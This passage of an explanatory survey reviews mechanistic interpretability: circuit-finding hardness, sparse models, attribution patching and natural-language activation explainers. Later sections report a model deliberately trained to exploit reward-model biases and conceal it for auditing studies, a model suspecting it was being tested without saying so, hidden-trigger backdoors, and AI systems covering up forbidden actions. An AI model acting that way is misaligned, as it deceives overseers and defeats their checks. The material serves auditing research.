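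Satisfiability (SAT) offers a precedent for this hope. It is NP-complete, but modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables, as Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*. Small contrived formulas can be much harder. *Benchmarks*, a page of results from the 2002 SAT competition, describes one with only 106 variables that no entrant solved, even though the five best solvers had six hours each. Its name, xor-chain, suggests that it consists of exclusive-or conditions. Simple elimination solves those quickly, so the formula was probably hard only for the kind of solver that entered.

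Some industrial formulas are hard to solve. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, ran a standard solver on 766 families of formulas. The formulas in each family encode whether a hardware design can go wrong within K steps, for K from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly with K in 333 families, faster but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fitted no pattern. Neither treewidth nor the number of conditions per variable distinguished the linear families from the exponential ones.

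A property called a proofdoor distinguished the linear families from the exponential ones. A proofdoor is a series of summaries that let a solver work through a formula one part at a time. Suppose a solver has to prove that a traffic-light controller never shows green in both directions within 100 steps. After a few steps it may derive "at most one light is green", and it never has to return to those steps. In the linear families, the solver usually derived small summaries like this in order. In the exponential families, the summaries that Zhang and colleagues sampled grew exponentially. Shuffling an easy formula, which leaves the logical problem unchanged, led to larger summaries and slowed the solver.

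*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) proves that a formula with small enough summaries has a short proof, which an idealised solver can find efficiently. But there is still no rigorous account of which real-world formulas are easy to solve.

Like SAT, finding the smallest circuit for one input is NP-complete, so it too could be easy for most trained networks. But when a SAT solver fails, it runs out of time and the user knows. A fast circuit-finding method always returns some circuit, and the auditor usually can't tell whether a much smaller one exists. The comparison also doesn't extend to circuits that have to work on all inputs, since finding those is probably harder than SAT.

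### Do failed searches show that trained networks are hard?

Adolfi and colleagues reply that the evidence so far suggests trained networks don't have a helpful structure. Different circuit-finding methods often disagree, many of the circuits are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts, and the methods do much better on some tasks than on others. Fast methods applied to a hard problem would produce results like these, but so would methods that search for the wrong thing, even if the search were easy.

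*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives one reason to suspect the second explanation. The post tests a pruning method that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The method looks for a few nodes that can do a task well with the rest of the network ablated. About 10 nodes were enough to complete "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", and similar sentences about girls with "she". The post then changed the right answers to "is" for boys and "when" for girls, which is nonsense, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate.

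The search found a circuit that scores well on the metric, but that circuit can't be the model's mechanism for the task, because the model doesn't do the task. A commenter on the post suggests that, with so many nodes to choose from, pruning can remove a combination whose effects cancel out in just the way needed for a good score. An unfaithful circuit may therefore result from a bad metric rather than from the difficulty of the search.

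The choice of unit also matters, because with badly chosen units even the smallest circuit could be large and confusing. Many researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too hard to interpret. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's.

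Better evidence would come from measuring how search time grows with network size, as Zhang and colleagues did for formulas, or from comparing the sizes of the circuits a search finds with a proven lower bound. Hadad and colleagues did the latter on their 31-neuron digit network, where greedy search sometimes found a circuit as small as the lower bound. This is mildly encouraging, but the network is tiny.

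### Redundancy makes one circuit easier to find and the mechanism harder to pin down

Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as a structure that could make trained networks easier to search. Suppose a behaviour in a network of 100 neurons requires five jobs, each done by a different neuron. Only one of the roughly 75 million sets of five neurons is then a sufficient circuit. If each job instead has its own group of ten interchangeable neurons, 10^5 sets are sufficient, or about one in 750.

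But if two auditors each found one of these circuits at random, the two circuits would have a 59 per cent chance of sharing no neurons. Redundancy also makes the behaviour harder to remove. Ablating any one of the five neurons would be enough without redundancy, but now the auditor has to ablate all ten neurons that can do one of the jobs. Only five of the 17 trillion possible sets of ten neurons meet that condition.

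Gao and colleagues found a real example in a small model trained on Python code. Two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal, which measured how deeply brackets were nested. They left the second layer out of their circuit and scaled up the first to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide real complexity, so they first checked that they could predict the second layer's signal from the first's with little loss of accuracy.

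The prompts can add to the ambiguity. The post on unfaithful circuits also used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with one boy and one girl. A circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. In 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 circuits passed the accuracy test, and many of them used only the second rule. Those circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81 per cent of such sentences.

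### What would a theorem about typical networks need?

One kind of theorem would assume a probability distribution over networks and show that a fast method works on nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues did this for estimating the average output of networks with random weights, and ARC's no-coincidence conjecture also refers to random circuits. Nobody has a comparable description of the networks that training produces, and any such description would vary with the data and the training method. A theorem of this kind would also be little use against tampering, because an attacker could choose one of the rare networks on which the method fails.

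The alternative is to find a structural parameter that stays small in trained networks, and a method that is slow only when that parameter is large. Adolfi and colleagues showed that small depth and small circuits are not enough, and suggest that experimenters look for other quantities that stay small in practice.

Sparsity, meaning that most weights are zero, does not rule out the worst case, because the network that encodes friendships is sparse. With 3,000 people and 100,000 friendships, only about one in 1,000 of its weights is nonzero. Limiting the number of inputs to each neuron would help more. If no neuron has more than four inputs, an auditor can work backwards from the output and ignore neurons with no path to it. That leaves at most 7,084 circuits of six neurons to test, however large the network is. The friendship network exceeds the four-input limit because its output neuron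 receives an input from every friendship.

Modularity would let an auditor search parts of a network separately. Twenty independent modules of 15 neurons have about 655,000 subsets in total, compared with 2 × 10^90 for all 300 neurons together. But evidence from SAT is discouraging, because modular formulas can still be hard. Zhang and colleagues studied families of formulas that divided into clusters with few links between them, and this was as true of the families whose difficulty grew exponentially as of those whose difficulty grew linearly.

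A model can use different circuits for inputs of the same kind, so an auditor may have to find several. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied Gemma-2-2B adding two numbers of one to eight digits. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by the effect of ablating each one. Linking the combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups. The model used different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

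Five searches are manageable, but adding two numbers is a simple task, and the number of groups depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 gave one group, and a cut-off near 1 gave 64. Ablating connections one at a time also misses backups that take over when a connection is removed.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for structure across scales. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, because the details average out. If the fine details of a network had a provably small effect on its behaviour, an auditor could ignore them and still give a guarantee. This would help with compact proofs, which now have to assume that the small irregularities in the weights all add up in the worst direction.

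The paper is a research agenda, and it leaves open what "scale" means in a neural network and when the details are safe to ignore. Ignoring them would be unsafe in a network with a hidden trigger, where a few weights could change the whole output.

### Training networks to have a helpful structure

Developers can also impose a helpful structure during training. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An auditor can confirm this sparsity by counting the zeros.

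The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string:

1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information through the model.
2. They held each node that was off at its average activation.
3. They used gradient descent to set the switches, rewarding accuracy and penalising the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve.
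4. They repeated this 256 times for each task and model to find the best settings for the search.

The method is a heuristic, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. It often left in unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand. Still, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the limit) that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit for nested brackets averages over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that very long lists would cause the model to make errors, and the prediction was correct. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

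These models are still not sparse enough for an exhaustive search. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, or about ten each. With ten inputs per neuron, a backwards search might have to test 10^14 circuits of 12 neurons. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

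The post on unfaithful circuits mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits, but it also reports that pruning can change what a node does. One node responded to girls' names in the pruned circuit and to boys' names in the full model. As a remedy, the commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. This stricter test may move the search for a circuit from NP to Σ₂ᵖ, because the circuit then has to work for every choice the adversary could make.

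Two later papers tested whether single weights or neurons can be interpreted. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated one weight at a time and had a language model write a short program describing where in a text the weight mattered. They then restored the weight only at the places the program picked out, and checked on new text whether this recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect. About 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still have no reliable explanation of this kind.

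In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons in each multilayer perceptron, of which only eight can be active at once. Another language model, given short descriptions of the neurons, was right 87 per cent of the time about which texts would activate them. It was right 60 per cent of the time for a dense model with the same prediction error, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

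For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability the model gave to its predicted word. The median circuit had 12 neurons. In a separate example, where the model predicted that a hungry boy would look for something to "eat", 11 neurons were enough. But removing those neurons left about a fifth of the original probability, so other parts of the model also contributed.

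### The cost, and the case for small models

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. One reason is that graphics processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, lists both problems as unsolved. Limiting activations may take less extra computation. In the models trained on children's stories, making the perceptrons about 2.3 times as wide offset a cut from 64 active neurons to 8. However, the model with 8 active neurons had eight times as many neurons as the dense model it matched.

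Gao and colleagues conclude that training frontier models this way is infeasible. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao still argues for fully understanding small models. He compares this to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from the output. He argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on future systems. Researchers could learn from an interpretable GPT-1 which mechanisms recur and how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also thinks progress would be measurable, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

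A commenter objects that no one can fully understand a capable model, since it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant details doesn't solve this, because being certain of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could make it wrong. The commenter once hoped that good arguments short of proof would be enough, but became less optimistic because models compensate for ablated components and contain attention heads that work against the right answer. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

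Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow areas, such as deception or refusal, to reduce the computation required.

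Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues against trying to make every part of a language model readable, because giving each dimension a single meaning would rule out superposition, and with it most of the concepts a network can represent. Yang proposes building in a few readable checkpoints whose values the rest of the computation has to use. In a customer-service system, for example, an auditor could read the refund amount and correct it before the system acted. The auditor would know where to look without searching for a circuit, but the computation between checkpoints would remain opaque. Most existing models of this type have a small neural component and work in only one domain.

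## What shortcuts do auditors use, and how far can the results be trusted?

Exact searches and proofs work only on small networks, so auditors of large models have to use approximations. Some methods estimate the effect of an intervention instead of performing it. Others study a more readable substitute for part of the model, or translate the model's activations into English. These methods are much faster than exact ones, but their errors can be hard to notice.

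### Estimating 32,000 patches at once

To patch an edge, an auditor replaces the activation it carries, a, with the activation a* from a corrupted prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour. The auditor measures the behaviour with a score m, such as how much more probable the right answer is than a wrong one. The exact effect of the patch is m(a*) − m(a), and measuring it takes one run of the model per edge.

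The gradient ∂m/∂a is the slope of the score at a. If the score changed at a constant rate all the way from a to a*, the effect would be the distance times the slope:

m(a*) − m(a) ≈ (a* − a) × ∂m/∂a

An activation usually consists of many numbers, so the auditor does this for each number and adds up the results. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges this way.

The formula saves so much work because a single backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train a network, gives the gradients for all components at once. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) treats GPT-2 small as 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 multilayer perceptrons, the input and the output. Each head has three inputs, so there are roughly 32,000 edges, and patching them one by one takes a run for each edge. EAP needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass. These give 157 outgoing activations and 445 gradients, and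 the score of any edge is one activation difference multiplied by one gradient.

The estimate is exact when the score changes at a constant rate. In the three-neuron network that outputs the larger of two numbers, an auditor could run the input (5, 3) and patch Y2 from 0 to 6, its value on (1, 7). The output is half the sum of the three neurons, so its slope with respect to Y2 is ½. The estimated rise is 6 × ½ = 3, which matches the actual rise from 5 to 8.

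The formula fails when the score is flat at the starting point but changes further along, a problem researchers call saturation. On the input (1, 3), the network outputs 3, and replacing x1 with 5 raises the output to 5. But near x1 = 1, a small increase in x1 lowers Y2 as much as it raises Y3, so the slope is zero and the formula predicts no change. Something similar can happen in a language model that is almost certain of its answer. Some scores make the problem worse. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, for example, is at its minimum of zero on the normal run, so its slope there is zero for every edge.

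One remedy is integrated gradients, which average the slopes at several points along the way instead of using only the slope at the starting point. When x1 is 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the slopes are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the correct answer, 2.

Following a separate path for every edge would take thousands of runs. EAP-IG, the version of EAP with integrated gradients, therefore moves the whole input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the normal one and averages the gradients along that one path. With five steps, this takes about a dozen passes, however many edges there are. But the rest of the network changes at the same time as each edge, so the result for a single edge is an approximation.

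### How good are the rankings?

Khadka compared EAP-IG with ACDC, the greedy search that patches edges one at a time, on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small. The faithfulness score was

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach f = 0.9 on five of the behaviours. Its last column is for Khadka's own method, a learned search.

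| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a war in a later year than it began | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Working out who received something | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Completing a simple syllogism | 108 | more than 3,000 | 290 |

EAP-IG does nearly as well as ACDC when a few edges account for most of the behaviour, but badly when many edges contribute. On the syllogism, ACDC's circuit of 108 edges shows that a small circuit exists, but EAP-IG's gradient scores rank some of the necessary edges too low. Khadka notes that the original analysis of EAP-IG had already found only a weak correlation between an edge's score and its true effect. ACDC also did poorly on naming a country's capital, where none of the three thresholds Khadka tried gave a circuit with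 a score above 0.72.

ACDC took between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour, so a sensible compromise is to shortlist components by gradient and then intervene only on those. A team at OpenAI did this with a misaligned model. The team compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and picked the 100 autoencoder features whose attribution differed most between the two. Many had obvious themes, such as "outrage" and "fraudulent". The team then measured each feature's causal effect on the bad behaviour in a separate test. This test can remove false alarms from the shortlist, but it can't recover a feature that the gradients missed.

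### A search learned by trial and error

ACDC and EAP-IG start from nothing for every new behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, to train one search policy for many behaviours:

1. EAP-IG ranks the edges, and the policy starts with the top 3,000.
2. At each step the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops.
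3. One run of the model measures the faithfulness of what is left.
4. The policy earns a reward for a smaller circuit and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven others. Without further training, its circuits for the new behaviours scored between 0.83 and nearly 1 and had 480 to 1,175 edges. Extra training on each new behaviour usually made the circuits more faithful and always made them smaller. The table's figures for pronouns, verbs and syllogisms were measured after this extra training.

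The policy had learned to do more than copy the ranking. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made from the same number of top-ranked edges. But ACDC's circuits were still smaller on nine of the ten. Training the policy took about 600,000 runs, and each use takes about 2,500, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC. The policy would therefore reduce the total number of runs only after about 100 behaviours, and only if the auditor skipped the extra training, which takes another 40,000 runs each time.

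Khadka checked that removing each circuit destroyed the behaviour, that random circuits of the same size didn't work, and that the circuits contained the components earlier researchers had found by hand. The circuits passed almost completely, containing 11 of 12 known components for verbs and all 7 for pronouns. But these tests are fairly lenient. A few hundred edges chosen at random from 32,000 would hardly ever reproduce a behaviour. The pronoun circuit has 628 edges, and a circuit that size can touch most of the model's 158 nodes, so finding seven particular nodes in it is weak evidence.

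### Circuits that change with the prompts

All these methods depend on the prompts that define the behaviour. *Certified Circuits*, which offers a guarantee against small changes in the dataset, reports how well EAP-IG's circuits carry over to a different kind of prompt. In the task of working out who received something, accuracy on prompts like those used to find the circuit peaked with 30 per cent of the edges. On the shifted prompts it peaked with 80 per cent, too many to count as much of a circuit. With the paper's certification procedure, the figures were 13 and 49 per cent. In the task about the years of a war, 4 per cent of the edges were enough in both cases, so some behaviours have much more stable circuits than others.

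Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that corrupting a prompt in different ways can identify different components, and that scoring by probabilities instead of logits (the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities) can reverse the ranking of the most important ones. A circuit found with a single set of prompts may therefore reflect the researchers' choices as much as the model.

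### Tracing a single answer through a replacement network

Circuit tracing gives up more exactness, because it studies an altered copy of the model in which a replacement network, such as a set of transcoders, takes the place of the multilayer perceptrons. Researchers also fix the attention patterns at the values they take on one prompt. The features' effects on one another are then almost entirely linear, and a backward pass gives each feature's contribution to each later one. Researchers keep only the largest contributions, which form an attribution graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

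A graph like this covers one prompt. It doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular positions, and it shows whatever the replacement network fails to reproduce only as unexplained error. The features are also fragile. Ladner and Althoff found that paraphrasing a whole sentence could replace most of a layer's 20 most active features. To check a graph, researchers have to change some of its features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

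In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, an attribution graph helped explain why the model gave a different answer from the one its tool returned. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The user asked the model to calculate a sum, whose correct answer was 491, with a tool that testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result did. The model had evidently worked out the sum in advance and relied on its own answer. This explanation was enough for the audit, even though it didn't identify the circuit that did the arithmetic.

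### Translating activations into text

The loosest methods turn an activation into words. A relatively simple one, the Jacobian lens, uses a single linear map per layer to list concepts the model represents there. Some of its readouts are noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that discards groups of activations with poor readouts and filters out spurious words.

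Other tools write whole sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, since there is no known correct meaning to check it against.

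The finished tools explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran several tests of whether the text meant what it appeared to mean:

- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the pair was probably not using a hidden code.
- Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.
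- The model had read that it would receive a reward for even numbers, and it gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. When they edited "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

The last two tests are interventions, so they show that the description captured something the model was using. They don't show that every sentence in a description is true, and many aren't. For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of statements about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 per cent of those that named something and 24 per cent of those that gave a detail such as a quotation. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

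Accurate reconstruction does not guard against this, because the second copy can learn to decode false statements as long as they vary systematically with the activation. In a test on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a pair first trained on deliberately false descriptions explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a normally trained pair. Yet over 99 per cent of the first pair's statements about the text were false, as were over 90 per cent of the second's.

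Auditors can reduce the risk by reading for themes and by trusting a statement more if it recurs at several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring statements were more often true, but they could only check statements about the text. Auditors are usually more interested in statements about what the model believes or intends, and nobody knows how often those are false.

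Tools that answer questions have another weakness, because the question itself suggests an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple changes of wording shifted the tools' scores by up to 10 per cent. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one tool made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

### Finding a planted objective

The best test of an auditing tool is whether it helps someone find a fault that is known to exist. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

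Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The biases included higher grades for recipes with chocolate and lower grades for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if it showed that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models.

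| Training data the agent could search | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| None | Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed; the sparse autoencoder didn't help |
| All of it | The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate; the sparse autoencoder didn't |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | Search alone worked well, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing |

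In a typical successful audit without access to the data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read descriptions of the model's activations. Some of the descriptions identified the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. Agents that could search all the data did worse than those that could search only the first stage. They assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

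Auditors can reach a finding like this without a complete causal account. The agents didn't have to identify the circuit that adds chocolate, let alone the smallest one, because a clue from the activations led them to a hypothesis they could support in other ways. The same happened in a real audit of early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before it switched languages. This led the auditors to look for and find training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. Once they had the faulty data, the reliability of the original clue no longer mattered.

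We can learn much less from the exercise about auditing models that appear clean, because the agents knew that something was wrong and only had to find out what. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from activations, which was reasonable but favoured their own tool. Success also depended on using the right layer. The output of a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor with only that autoencoder could easily have missed the objective.

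Another experiment shows how such a tool can miss something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, using the tool's descriptions of activations at 50 random points in each response. In 7 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions revealed this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of responses, although the model never wrote it down. But in a test about blackmail, they revealed it less often than the model's own writing did. The descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at words right next to where the model had written it. If a tool can miss a thought that the model has just written down, its failure to detect an unwritten thought is poor evidence that the thought is absent.

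### Anthropic turns away from full explanation

Tools of this kind have changed some laboratories' goals. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic uses monitors based on tools that do this to check its models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the error rates above. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

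Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. One is the worry that models may reason without writing it down. This worry extends beyond Anthropic's models, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

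The team has also found in practice that a complete account of a model's mechanisms is difficult to achieve, which isn't a claim about computational hardness. The theorems on circuits may be part of the explanation, but badly chosen features or the amount of detail in a large model would cause the same difficulty. The change of priorities therefore isn't evidence that trained networks are worst cases, and it doesn't refute Leo Gao's argument for fully understanding small models.

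### A checklist for circuit claims

Auditors who rely on approximate methods need to know how the researchers used them. Lan and colleagues point to two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later showed that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because of the methods the studies used.

Researchers have no agreed standard for reporting circuits. Lan and colleagues call for the research community to develop one on a public platform, where people could post replications, failures and criticisms of a study at any time. They compare this to the rules for reporting gene-activity experiments, which specify the minimum information a reader needs to interpret and repeat the work. Their tables of common mistakes are only a starting point, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.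 Most of the questions below adapt their suggestions to circuits, but the one about repeated searches comes from the work on unstable circuits.

- Did the researchers intervene on the components, or only observe that their activations correlate with the behaviour? If they used gradients, did they confirm the important edges by patching them?
- Does the circuit reproduce the behaviour by itself, and does removing it from the full model stop the behaviour?
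- Does removing any single component make the circuit worse?
- Did they try several kinds of corrupted prompt, and how much did the circuit change?
- Do the same components matter when the score uses probabilities instead of logits?
- If they repeat the search with paraphrased prompts or a different sample, which components reappear?
- Does the circuit work on prompts they didn't use to find it, including some designed to make it fail?
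- Did they test random examples or all of them, and did they report the failures?
- Does the same method also find a convincing circuit in a network with random weights, or for scrambled answers?
- If the circuit consists of features, how often does a feature stay inactive although its concept is present?
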